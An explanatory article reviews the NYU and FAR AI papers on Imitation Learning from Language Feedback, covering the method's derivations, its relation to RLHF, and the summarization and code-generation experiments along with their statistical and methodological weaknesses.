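# Imitation learning from language feedback: the NYU papers on training language models with written criticism

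## How the method works and how its authors justify it

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) trains a language model on improved versions of its own writing. A person criticizes a text the model has written in ordinary prose, a model rewrites the text to address the criticism, and the developers train the original model on the rewrite. Researchers at New York University and FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, developed ILF between 2022 and 2024. They tried it on summarizing Reddit posts and writing short Python programs.

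In the training step, called fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which makes it more likely to write similar texts. The examples can be answers people write for the purpose, but good answers take time to write. Comparison feedback takes less work, because a judge only has to mark the better of two outputs. Developers use many such marks to train a reward model, which scores any output by its predicted quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to write outputs that score well, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, generate N outputs for each request and keep the one with the highest score, which takes extra computation every time someone uses the model.

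A comparison records which output a judge preferred but not why. In *Imitation learning from language feedback*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the ILF authors give the example of a learner that cannot tell whether the judge liked its run because it reached the goal or because it went to the right. One sentence of criticism would make the reason clear. *Text2Grad*, a later method that turns written critiques into training signals for particular stretches of text, starts from the same objection to bare scores. The ILF authors concede that comparisons are much easier to collect than good written feedback, so written feedback may not provide more information per hour of a judge's time, even if each judgment contains more.

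### The papers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues presented a first version of the method at a workshop in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), using 100 pieces of feedback they had written themselves. Two papers followed in March 2023. Jérémy Scheurer led the one on summarization, with six co-authors who included Angelica Chen, Ethan Perez and Tomasz Korbak. The same seven people and Samuel R. Bowman wrote the one on code, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), which gave the algorithm a general form. All eight then merged the two studies into *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), which the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published in February 2024 with Chen and Scheurer as equal first authors.

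### One round of ILF

In an example from the code paper, the task is to write a function that adds up every other element of a list, starting with the first. The model's first output, x₀, adds up the whole list. A person explains in written feedback, f, that the code sums every element instead of every other one, and that stepping through the list two at a time before summing would fix it. A refinement model receives the task, x₀ and f, and writes several new versions, or refinements. A selection step picks a good one, x₁, and the developers fine-tune the original model on the task paired with x₁.

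That training pair omits the first output and the feedback. The fine-tuned model receives only the task and has to produce in one step what previously took a draft, a criticism and a rewrite, so nobody needs to supply feedback once the model is in use. The developers can repeat the process on the new model's outputs, although the main experiments stopped after one round.

Selection works differently for the two tasks. For code, Chen and colleagues used unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program returns the right result for given inputs. They asked for feedback only on programs that failed the tests, and kept only refinements that passed. When several refinements for the same programming problem passed, they chose one at random. Their refinement model was a copy of the original model that they had fine-tuned to write refinements.

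Summaries have no such test, so the group used a language model to choose among refinements. They assumed that every first summary could be better and generated five refinements of each. The model that chooses, which they call InstructRM, is instruction-tuned. Its prompt contains the post, the old summary, the feedback and the new summary, followed by a question about whether the new summary incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Because the answer varies with the wording of the question, the group averaged the score over five wordings and kept the refinement with the highest average.

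InstructRM measures how well a refinement agrees with the comment, and the merged article treats this as a measure of quality. That works only if the comment is good. If an annotator complains about something trivial, a refinement that fixes it will score well and go into the training set. Bad feedback on a program does less harm, since a misguided rewrite will usually fail the tests and be discarded.

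### A target distribution, and how to sample from it

Why should this procedure improve the model? Both the code paper and the merged article answer with a derivation that starts from an ideal. A language model M assigns a probability M(x) to every possible text x. One can describe the goal of training as another such assignment, the target T:

T(x) ∝ exp(β·R(x))

Here R(x) is the reward, a number for the quality of x as an answer to the task, and β sets how strongly the target favors high rewards. Training should bring M close to T, and the authors measure the gap by the KL divergence, averaged over tasks:

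KL(T‖M) = Σ T(x)·log[T(x)/M(x)]

Only the term −Σ T(x)·log M(x) in this expression depends on M. This is the cross-entropy loss, which ordinary supervised learning minimizes when its examples come from T. If it were possible to sample from T, fine-tuning on those samples would be enough.

Nobody can sample directly from the target distribution T, because texts that score well are hard to find, even though any given text is easy to score. The derivation therefore uses importance sampling, a standard technique for learning about one distribution from samples of another. The technique draws texts from a proposal distribution q and gives each the weight w = T(x)/q(x). If q produces a text twice as often as T would, that text gets a weight of one half. It works badly when q is far from T, because almost every sample then has a negligible weight.

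Human feedback enters the theory through the choice of q. To draw from ILF's proposal, one draws a first output from the model, a comment from a person and a refinement from the refinement model:

q(x₁) = Σ M(x₀)·H(f given x₀)·F(x₁ given x₀ and f)

H stands for the human annotators and F for the refinement model, and the sum runs over all possible first outputs and comments. For code, the formula also includes the two unit-test filters. The researchers hope that refinements written with the help of criticism are closer to T than the model's unaided outputs.

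### The reviewer's objection

In the March 2023 version of the code paper, the derivation ended there, with a weighted loss, but the experiments used no weights. *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, a draft of the replies to the journal's reviewers, quotes one reviewer's objection that the mathematics was interesting but had little to do with the method, which never used the importance-sampling equation. The method could not have used it, because computing the weight requires dividing by q(x), which involves an intractable sum over everything a model might write and everything a person might say about it. The reviewer thought a few lines setting out the sampling steps would serve the reader better.

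The authors answered that they had deleted the missing explanation by mistake, and they put it back. It has two steps. The published article first assumes that q is roughly constant across the refinements, on the ground that human feedback is of high quality. A constant q cancels when one divides each weight by the total, and so does the unknown constant in T:

wᵢ = exp(β·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·Rⱼ)

In the next step, β goes to infinity, which puts all the weight on the refinement with the highest reward. Suppose a task has three refinements, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At β = 1 their weights are about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so training would draw on all three. At β = 10 the weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. In the limit, the loss for the task reduces to −log M(x₁), where x₁ is the best refinement. This is supervised learning on the best refinement, which is what ILF does with summaries.

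The first of these steps is hard to accept, because good feedback might make the refinements good without making them equally probable. (In the review responses, the authors phrase the assumption as all refinements being of "equally good quality", but then there would be no point in selecting among them.) The probabilities of whole texts vary widely. At β = 10, a refinement with a reward of 0.9 gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of one with a reward of 0.3 if the two are equally probable. If the worse refinement were 400 times less probable under q than the better one, their correct weights would be equal. For summaries of 40 tokens (words or fragments of words), an average difference of 16 percent in the probability of each token is enough to produce that 400-fold difference.

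The second step makes the first unnecessary. Given a fixed handful of refinements with no tie for the top score, the best one gets all the weight as β grows without bound, whatever their probabilities under q. But in the same limit, T puts all its probability on the highest-scoring of all possible texts. The best of five refinements is not that text, or anything like a sample from T. The limit also fits poorly with the article's stated aim. Chen and colleagues contrast ILF with reinforcement learning because ILF teaches a model to produce a diverse set of good outputs, but in the limit the target has only one text per task.

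The justification is somewhat stronger for the code version. Its reward is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails, so all the refinements that survive the filter have the same reward. If q is constant, which is still an assumption, they also have the same weight at any β, and choosing one of them at random is a fair approximation.

The part of the argument that holds up is modest. Raising the probability of texts that are better than the model's usual output will pull the model toward them. This is equally true of summaries that people write from scratch and of the best of 64 ordinary samples. The merged article comes close to granting this when it says that language feedback "simply allows us easier access to these refinements." The code paper does offer a guarantee that its filtered proposal puts more probability on correct programs than the model does, but the filter ensures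 this with or without feedback. Feedback is useful when the model's own samples include no correct programs for a filter to keep, and Chen and colleagues trained only on tasks where that was the case. Experiments are needed to determine whether feedback yields better texts than the alternatives, and how much it costs.

### The second derivation

The summarization paper gets to the same training step by variational inference, a family of methods for approximating a distribution that is too complicated to compute. Let h(x) be the probability that a person would judge output x to be of high quality. The aim is to maximize log Σ M(x)·h(x), the log-probability that the model's output is a good one. The sum runs over all texts and is out of reach, so the group works with a lower bound on it, which holds for any distribution q:

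log Σ M(x)·h(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·log[M(x)·h(x)/q(x)]

Expectation-maximization raises the bound by alternating between an E-step, which improves q while the model stays fixed, and an M-step, which improves the model while q stays fixed. In ILF, collecting feedback and refinements is the E-step and fine-tuning is the M-step.

The M-step is sound because the only part of the bound that depends on the model is Σ q(x)·log M(x), and maximizing this term is supervised learning on samples from q.

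The argument for the E-step is looser. The best possible q is the model's own distribution reweighted by quality, M(x)·h(x), rescaled to sum to one. The group instead uses the distribution of the refinements reweighted by exp(R/λ), where λ is a temperature, the inverse of the β above. They argue informally that samples from this q ought to be better than the model's own, because the first output is already reasonable, the feedback is informative, and R favors refinements that follow it. That is plausible, but it does not show that the bound goes up, because an excellent refinement can be so unlike anything the model would write that the bound falls. Expectation-maximization normally guarantees that no round makes the objective worse, and ILF loses that guarantee here.

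The experiments differ from this derivation in two more ways. First, ILF always takes the top-scoring refinement, whereas sampling in proportion to the weights would pick it only 44 percent of the time in the example above at β = 1. Second, the theory assumes that the same model writes the first outputs and learns from the refinements. For the summaries, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-001, known as FeedME, wrote both the first outputs and the refinements. The group then fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on the refinements, because OpenAI did not allow customers to fine-tune FeedME.

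### How close is this to RLHF?

The group presents the second derivation as evidence of kinship with RLHF, and the link runs through Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Korbak and Perez are also ILF authors. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, E[r(x)] − λ·KL(M‖M₀), where M₀ is the original model. Now define a target T′(x) = M₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z, with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A few lines of algebra turn the RLHF objective into

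λ·log Z − λ·KL(M‖T′)

Since Z does not depend on M, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from M to T′. In Bayesian terms, the original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and T′ is the posterior. This half of the comparison is well supported. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof and notes that the result was already known in earlier work on control as inference.

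The ILF half is less so. The table sets the three formulations side by side.

| | Target | Original model as prior | Divergence that training minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | M₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) | Yes | From model to target (reverse KL) |
| ILF, first derivation | exp(β·R(x)) | No | From target to model (forward KL) |
| ILF, second derivation | M(x)·h(x), for which the group substitutes reweighted refinements | The current model, before the substitution | From q to model (forward KL) |

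Without a prior, the target distribution T in the first derivation can put nearly all its probability on gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible strings of 48 tokens (the maximum length of a summary in the experiments), and almost all of them are gibberish. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 10, the best string has only about 22,000 times the weight of the worst, which is far too little to offset the number of gibberish strings. With no limit on length, the weights add up to infinity, so T is not a probability distribution. RLHF avoids this problem because M₀ gives gibberish almost no probability. ILF avoids it in practice because a language model writes the refinements. The assumption of a constant q in effect introduces a prior, because weighting samples from q by exp(βR), without dividing by q, gives a sample from a distribution proportional to q(x)·exp(βR(x)).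 This is the reweighted distribution of refinements from the second derivation, with the whole process of drafting, criticism and rewriting as the prior.

In the second derivation, an exact E-step in the first round would have the same target as RLHF if h(x) is proportional to exp(R(x)/λ). Later rounds would have different targets, because the prior changes each round. After k exact rounds the target is M₀(x)·exp(k·R(x)/λ), which is RLHF's target with a KL penalty k times weaker. As k grows, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring texts. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It is also the optimum of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and they consider it a flaw in the objective even when the reward is perfect. They acknowledge that in summarization one may want only the best output, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's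 uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Taken to their limits, both ILF derivations lead to the collapse that RLHF's penalty is meant to prevent, though one round of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples stops far short of it.

Forward KL penalizes a model for giving little probability to texts that are likely under the target, and computing it requires samples from the target or a substitute. Reverse KL penalizes a model for writing texts that are unlikely under the target, and computing it requires the model's own samples with a score for each. RLHF minimizes reverse KL, so it directly lowers the probability of bad outputs. ILF minimizes forward KL by training only on good refinements, and it never uses the bad first drafts as examples to avoid.

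Korbak and colleagues class supervised training with the forward-KL methods, which they say are not equivalent to reinforcement learning because the average runs over the target's texts instead of the model's. ILF resembles RLHF only in the general shape of its target, although *Imitation learning from language feedback* describes the algorithm as Bayesian inference "just like RLHF". The same post also describes ILF's supervised fine-tuning as standing "in stark contrast to RLHF", which is more accurate mathematically.

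## Summarization experiments judged by human readers

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) first tests whether models can act on written criticism, which ILF requires. Models were given sentences containing one to ten offensive words, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", and told to remove up to three specific ones and leave the rest unchanged. The output had to match the target text exactly. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 8.2 percent, and the two smaller ones scored less than 2 percent. Instruction tuning did not help, since the instruction-tuned model FeedME scored 35.8 percent.

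The group concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and worked with those from then on. The test supports this only loosely, because it included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters and the best one still failed at a mechanical edit most of the time. The threshold is also specific to the GPT-3 generation of models. The merged article omits the test.

### The dataset

The main study used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The group used 5,000 posts for training, 700 for development and validation, and 698 for the final test. It hired 31 annotators through the data-labeling company Surge AI. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000 in total. The group released the dataset as SLF5K.

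FeedME generated three summaries of each post. One annotator then compared two of them, wrote feedback on the most important shortcoming of the third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The same person therefore supplied the data for every method in the study: comparisons for a reward model, feedback for ILF, and summaries for ordinary supervised training. The feedback was about coverage (the summary left out something important) in 77 percent of cases, accuracy in 16 percent, and coherence in 5 percent.

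The annotators' summaries are a demanding standard for a model, since judges preferred them to the Reddit users' own 72 percent of the time. The judging was noisy, though. On a sample of ten posts, two annotators agreed about which summary was better 70 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. Such noise pulls every win rate toward 50 percent.

### Win rates against human summaries

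For the final test, annotators ranked different methods' summaries of the same post. The table gives each method's win rate against the annotators' ideal summaries, in percent with standard errors, for models trained on 5,000 samples. The group ran two separate evaluations.

| Method | Main evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5 ± 1.6 | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7 | – |
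| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write feedback, then a refinement | – | 26.1 ± 1.7 |
| FeedME, best-of-64 with a reward model | above ILF | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
| ILF, best-of-64 with a reward model | – | 50.8 ± 1.9 |

Scheurer and colleagues write that ILF outperformed fine-tuning on human summaries. In the main evaluation it was 2.4 points ahead. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(1.7² + 1.7²), which is also 2.4. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in three. The errors are not fully independent, because both methods were tested on the same posts and compared with the same human summaries, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller. But when annotators ranked the same outputs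 again in the second evaluation, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. ILF was also ahead with 100 and with 1,000 training samples, which is some evidence in its favor. The results suggest that ILF did about as well as training on human summaries, but nobody has shown it to be better.

Even a tie is interesting, because the refinements were worse texts than the human summaries. The group explains the result by suggesting that a model can imitate the refinements more easily. Plain GPT-3 predicts them better (an average loss of 1.37, against 1.61 for human summaries), and the code experiments are consistent with this explanation. The group also tuned the training settings on human summaries and reused them for the refinements, so the settings did not favor ILF.

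Fine-tuning GPT-3 on FeedME's first summaries, with no human input, produced a better model than FeedME. That accounts for 4.8 of the 8.8 points by which ILF beat FeedME. The other 4.0 points, about 1.7 standard errors, came from training on refinements instead of first summaries.

### Best-of-64 and the "human-level" result

The group tested ILF against best-of-64 sampling, which used the comparisons. They trained OPT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as a reward model to classify whether a summary was excellent. It predicted the annotators' preferences on new pairs 73.4 percent of the time. FeedME then wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. This method beat ILF by 45.1 percent to 36.0 percent in the second evaluation. The group did not compare ILF with RLHF itself, but used best-of-64 as a stand-in because it often performs about as well.

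The claim of human-level summarization is based on a 50.8 percent win rate, which comes from combining the two methods. The ILF model writes 64 summaries of each post and the reward model picks one. This combination needs both kinds of feedback.

The 50.8 percent win rate comes from the second evaluation, where every score was higher. The ILF summaries were the same texts in both evaluations, yet their win rate rose from 31.3 to 36.0 percent, and the rate for the model trained on human summaries rose from 28.9 to 35.4. The group attributes the increases to noise among annotators and to the different set of methods being ranked. The increases are larger than most of the gaps between the fine-tuned models, so scores are comparable only within one evaluation. The preprint's main chart shows the 50.8 percent alongside the main evaluation's results, with a caution in the text, but the right comparison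 is with ILF's 36.0 percent.

The group thinks comments and comparisons teach a model different things, because the combined method beat best-of-64 on FeedME by 5.7 points, a little over two standard errors. But the two methods also start from different models. Best-of-64 on the GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries would have been a useful control, since that model was level with ILF when each wrote a single summary. If it had also reached about 50 percent, the gain would not have been specific to comments. One of the journal's reviewers asked for a related control, best-of-64 with plain GPT-3. In *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, the group replied that human evaluation was too expensive to test both models and that FeedME was the stronger one.

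### What the feedback contributed

The group also had FeedME rewrite its summaries without any feedback, telling it only to write a better one, to test whether the comments improved the refinements. Judges compared each version with the first summary, and crowd workers checked whether the rewrite addressed the main point in the annotator's comment. The standard errors are all about 2 points.

| Version | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the main point |
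|---|---|---|
| Rewrite without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Rewrite with feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Rewrite with feedback, best of five by InstructRM | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The comments certainly changed what the model wrote. With feedback it fixed the main point in 49.6 percent of cases instead of 30.8, a difference of about six standard errors. The effect on quality is less certain. Feedback raised the preference rate by 4.5 points, about one and a half standard errors, and selection added another 5.2. About half of the total improvement over an even split came from merely asking for a better summary. Even the selected refinements, the kind that ILF trains on, missed the main point more than two times in five. (The human summaries did best on this measure, but the person who wrote each one had just written the comment too.)

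These figures describe only the refinements. The group did not fine-tune a model on rewrites made without feedback, so there is no way to tell how much of the trained model's 31.3 percent is due to the comments.

### The longest refinement

InstructRM was a weak selector. On 200 development posts, judges preferred its choice to a randomly chosen refinement 56.0 percent of the time. Each of its five wordings of the question, used alone, scored between 50.0 and 58.0 percent. Choosing the longest of the five refinements scored 65.0 percent, as good as the group's two reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons (63.3 and 61.8 percent).

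The authors nevertheless wrote in the preprint's caption that InstructRM performed best. After a journal reviewer complained that the naive length rule was "way better", they corrected the caption but defended choosing InstructRM. They replied that they did not want to rely on a spurious heuristic, and that human raters commonly pick the longer text even when the content is the same.

That is a decent reason not to select by length, but it creates a problem for the rest of the study, which also relied on human raters. If they favor longer text, the win rates partly measure length. The average lengths in the appendix are consistent with this. The annotators' summaries averaged 41.0 tokens and comfortably beat both the Reddit users' own, at 32.5, and FeedME's first summaries, at 29.3. Refinements are probably longer than first drafts too, since most comments asked for missing content. Neither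 the preprint nor Chen and colleagues give the lengths of the refinements or of the trained models' summaries, so readers cannot check how much of ILF's gain comes from length.

Longer summaries may be better. The judges' instructions ranked covering the important information first and conciseness near the bottom, so a judge who preferred a fuller summary was often following those instructions. Comparing only summaries of similar length would help to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

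### What the feedback cost

The group timed the annotators on the development posts, leaving out cases under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a comment 182.5 and an ideal summary 195.5. At these rates, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours, 5,000 comments about 253 and 5,000 ideal summaries about 272.

Criticizing a summary was thus only 7 percent quicker than writing a good one. The true difference may be larger, because the annotators wrote the ideal summary last, after reading the post and thinking about what the first summary lacked. Still, criticizing texts of 48 tokens was not much easier than writing them, contrary to the usual argument for feedback. The difference could be greater for long documents, which take hours to write from scratch, but the experiments did not include any.

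Written feedback looks worse than comparisons. The reward model trained on comparisons needed a third as much annotator time and gave better summaries, though it required generating 64 summaries for each post. In the review responses, the authors speculate that written feedback may still be cheaper overall. They lacked the resources to test this, and their summarization results suggest the opposite.

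Later researchers tried other ways to get good summaries from fewer samples or smaller models. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes a method that matched PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, on summarization with 20 percent of the samples. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2025) uses feedback from language models, and its 8-billion-parameter model was better than a model nearly ten times its size at writing summaries that people prefer.

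### How far training moved the model

Earlier work had found that models optimized for human preferences pick up more undesirable behavior the further they move from the original model. The group therefore measured the KL divergence between plain GPT-3 and each fine-tuned version. ILF moved the model furthest, by 1.10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), averaged over the fine-tuned model's own texts. Training on first summaries moved it by 0.83 and training on human summaries by 0.55. Averaging over GPT-3's texts gives the same order. The preprint's prose ranks human summaries second, but its table ranks them last.

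This surprised the group, who had expected refinements to change the model less because they are closer to what it already writes. They suggest the larger change may partly explain ILF's larger gains. The table gives little support for that, since the model trained on human summaries changed least and still did at least as well as the one trained on first summaries.

The measurement also has little to do with summarizing, because the group sampled 2,000 texts of 64 tokens from each model without giving it a post or asking it for anything. The figure for best-of-64, 3.17 nats, comes from the formula log 64 − 63/64 and measures how much selection changes FeedME's output. Because the starting model is different, this figure isn't comparable with the others.

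### More than one round

The group tried repeated rounds of ILF on a small scale, with 100 comments per round. After one round, they trained the model further on 100 refinements of its own summaries and compared it with one trained on 100 more refinements of FeedME's summaries. Judges preferred the model trained on refinements of its own summaries 53.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 1.9.

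The advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline, GPT-3 trained all at once on 200 or 300 first-round refinements. Against these models, two rounds of ILF won 49.4 percent of the time and three rounds won 50.9 percent. The ILF models had been trained in stages, so to control for this difference, the group also pooled the refinements from all rounds and trained a fresh GPT-3 on them. This model won 55.6 percent of the time with three rounds of data, but only 48.9 percent with two. The group hypothesized that training in stages causes catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They could not explain why pooling did not help with two rounds.

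Forgetting could plausibly explain the one good result among several null ones, but so could noise. The experiments also used sample sizes at which ILF had no visible effect to build on. With 100 samples, a single round gave a win rate of 19.6 percent against human summaries, the same as training on first summaries and slightly below FeedME's 20.8 percent. When a reviewer called the claim of continuous improvement an overstatement, the authors agreed that the evidence was limited.

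### The stronger result of 2022

In the 2022 workshop paper by Scheurer and colleagues, 100 pieces of feedback seemed to be enough for roughly human-level summarization. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 refined summaries, and its summaries then beat human ones 51.0 percent of the time. The win rate was 44 percent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the initial, unrefined summaries, 35 percent for the instruction-tuned model and 19 percent for plain GPT-3.

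Much of the difference comes from the test. The human summaries in 2022 were written by the Reddit users themselves, and those are much easier to beat than the annotators' summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so the standard error was 5 points, and one of the paper's authors judged the summaries for the main result.

ILF beat the other methods in 2022 but only tied with them at 100 samples in 2023. The group attributes this difference, which an easier test does not explain, mainly to the feedback. In 2022, two of the authors wrote the feedback, under instructions to mention how the summary could improve. One summary asked whether a woman should confront her boyfriend about visiting an old flame. The comment on it was several sentences long and called for dropping the word "committed" and adding that the visit came early in the relationship, that he had denied it when they were both drunk,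 and that he had lied before. A comment like this contains most of the ideal summary. The crowdsourced comments used in 2023 averaged 20 tokens and named one shortcoming, in whatever form the annotator liked.

Other results fit this explanation. In 2022, judges preferred the rewrite to the first summary 50.3 percent of the time without feedback and 60.5 percent with it, a gain about twice as large as in 2023. The 2022 selector used a text-embedding model to pick the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment. That worked when comments described the ideal summary, but on the crowdsourced comments it did no better than chance (48.3 percent).

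The group lists several other differences between the studies, including the prompts and training settings, but did not test them separately. The training settings could matter a good deal, because the model went through its 100 examples four times in 2022 and only once in 2023. The later model may therefore have learned less from the same amount of data, whatever the quality of the comments.

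## Code generation experiments judged by unit tests

Unit tests replace the human judges in the code experiments, so a preference for longer answers cannot affect the scores. One task is to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Chen and colleagues show a faulty program that sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. It gives the right answer on the example in the task description, where every number is positive, but fails on a list with a negative number or a zero. According to the feedback, the code adds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and "needs to disregard negatives and 0." The repaired program has one extra line, which removes zeros and negative numbers before sorting.

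### The design

The code generation experiments use Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 exercises for beginners. Each exercise has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. The NYU group put one test in the prompt to show the expected format and kept the other two hidden. With only two hidden tests, some programs that pass may still be wrong. A later version, MBPP+, has 35 times as many tests, according to *DolphCoder* (2024).

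The model was CodeGen-Mono, an open code-generation model with 6.1 billion parameters. It wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and on 321 exercises all 30 failed. For each of these, annotators from Surge AI looked at up to ten failed programs and picked one that seemed easy to fix. They wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it, without giving whole lines of code. Then they corrected the program with as few edits as possible. The researchers kept an annotation only if the corrected program passed all the tests and stayed close to the original, and if they had checked the written comment and found it correct. That left 195 annotations.

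The group trained the refinement model on 44 of the annotated exercises to produce the human repair from the faulty program and the comment. This model then wrote 30 refinements for each of 128 other exercises. At least one refinement passed the tests on 78 of these, and the group fine-tuned the original CodeGen-Mono on one passing refinement per exercise. They tested the fine-tuned model on 100 further exercises, including some that the original model could already solve.

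The scores are pass@1 and pass@10, the estimated chances that one program, or at least one of ten, passes all the tests. If c of the 30 programs for an exercise are correct, the estimate for that exercise is

pass@k = 1 − C(30 − c, k) / C(30, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 3 correct programs out of 30, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is 72 percent.

### Whether the refinements used the feedback

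Before training the refinement model, the group tested whether plain CodeGen-Mono could use comments. With one worked example in the prompt, 2.0 percent of its refinements passed, and pass@10 was 13.8 percent. When the group shuffled the comments so that each program came with a comment about a different program, the figures fell to 0.4 and 4.0 percent. The content of the comments therefore mattered, although the model still failed on most exercises.

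A journal reviewer was not satisfied with this control, because an irrelevant comment might distract the model and make it do worse than no comment would. The reviewer suggested a bare instruction such as "Fix the code", but expected relevant feedback to still work better. *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* replies that a prompt without feedback is shorter and gives the model fewer steps of computation, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. The authors wanted to run it anyway but prioritized other experiments.

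The control matters more for the fine-tuned refinement model, which generated the training data. Fine-tuning on 44 examples raised its pass@1 from 2 to 19 percent and its pass@10 from 13.8 to 47 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from learning what a typical MBPP repair looks like, regardless of the comment. In a sample of 50 human comments, 36 percent dealt with formatting errors, which a model might learn to correct without being told. Training another refinement model on the same 44 repairs with the comments removed would have shown how much the comments contributed.

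### Results

The table gives percentage scores on the 100 test exercises. InstructGPT is the group's name for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to the FeedME model from the summarization study. The two rows with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from an appendix that Chen and colleagues added to the journal article.

| Programs used for fine-tuning CodeGen-Mono | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements by the fine-tuned refinement model, human feedback (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
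| Refinements by GPT-3.5, human feedback (ILF) | 34 | 68 |
| Refinements by GPT-4, human feedback (ILF) | 32 | 65 |
| Human repairs | 33 | 68 |
| None (the original model, or "zero-shot") | 26 | 59 |
| InstructGPT's refinements and feedback, two examples in the prompt | 25 | 59 |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22 | 63 |
| InstructGPT's refinements and feedback, one example in the prompt | 19 | 55 |

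The 38 percent relative gain in pass@1 reported in the preprint's abstract is ILF's improvement over the original model, from 26 to 36 percent. The article's abstract instead reports a rise from 22 to 36 percent, because it compares ILF with the model trained on MBPP's reference solutions. That model is the baseline in the article's results table, whereas the preprint's table called it a "gold standard" and used the original model as the baseline.

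The change followed a reviewer's complaint that a reader of the abstract could miss how small the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was. Training on human repairs gave a pass@1 of 33 percent, only 3 points less than ILF, and the same pass@10. The authors replied that ILF is meant to improve a model without human repairs or reference solutions, so the original model was the right baseline. The published abstract compares ILF with ordinary fine-tuning, as the reviewer wanted, but gives the figure for the weaker of the two fine-tuned models, which had a lower pass@1 than the original model. This increased the gap reported in the abstract from 10 points to 14. The abstract mentions that ILF also beat training on human repairs, but omits the 3-point margin.

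### What 100 exercises can show

Neither version gives error bars, but one can estimate them roughly. If every exercise were either always solved or never solved, a score of 36 percent on 100 exercises would have a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100), or 4.8 points. The true figure is somewhat lower because the model solves many exercises only some of the time. *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning about code, reports noise of about 1.5 points from the choice of 800 questions, equivalent to about 4.2 points for 100. The original CodeGen-Mono's pass@1 was 31 percent on the whole of MBPP and 26 percent on the 100 test exercises, so the choice of exercises alone changed its score by half as much as ILF did.

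But all the methods were tested on the same items, as with the summaries, so differences between methods are more reliable than the individual scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and two methods' results have correlation ρ across exercises, the standard error of the difference is 4·√(2(1 − ρ)).

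| Correlation ρ | Standard error of the difference | ILF's 10-point lead over the original model | ILF's 3-point lead over human repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 1.8 standard errors | 0.5 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 4.0 points | 2.5 standard errors | 0.8 standard errors |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points | 4.0 standard errors | 1.2 standard errors |

ILF's improvement on the original model is probably real, since models fine-tuned from the same starting point should succeed and fail on mostly the same exercises. Its lead over human repairs could easily be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises researchers to publish paired differences with their standard errors, along with the correlations between models' scores. Those figures would have let readers calculate the uncertainty in both comparisons instead of guessing.

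The estimates also leave out variation between training runs. With only 78 training examples, a different random choice among the passing refinements might have changed the result by a point or two. The group tuned the training settings for every method except ILF, which used the settings that worked best for MBPP's reference solutions. Tuning them for ILF might have raised its score.

### Why the reference solutions taught so little

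The reference solutions and the refinements were programs for the same 78 exercises, and both sets passed the tests. Yet training on the refinements gave a pass@1 of 36 percent, compared with 22 percent for the reference solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions are written in a style less familiar to the model. To check, they measured each program's perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts poorly. More of the reference solutions than of the refinements or human repairs had a perplexity above 100, although the three distributions looked similar overall. The group gave the same explanation for its summarization results.

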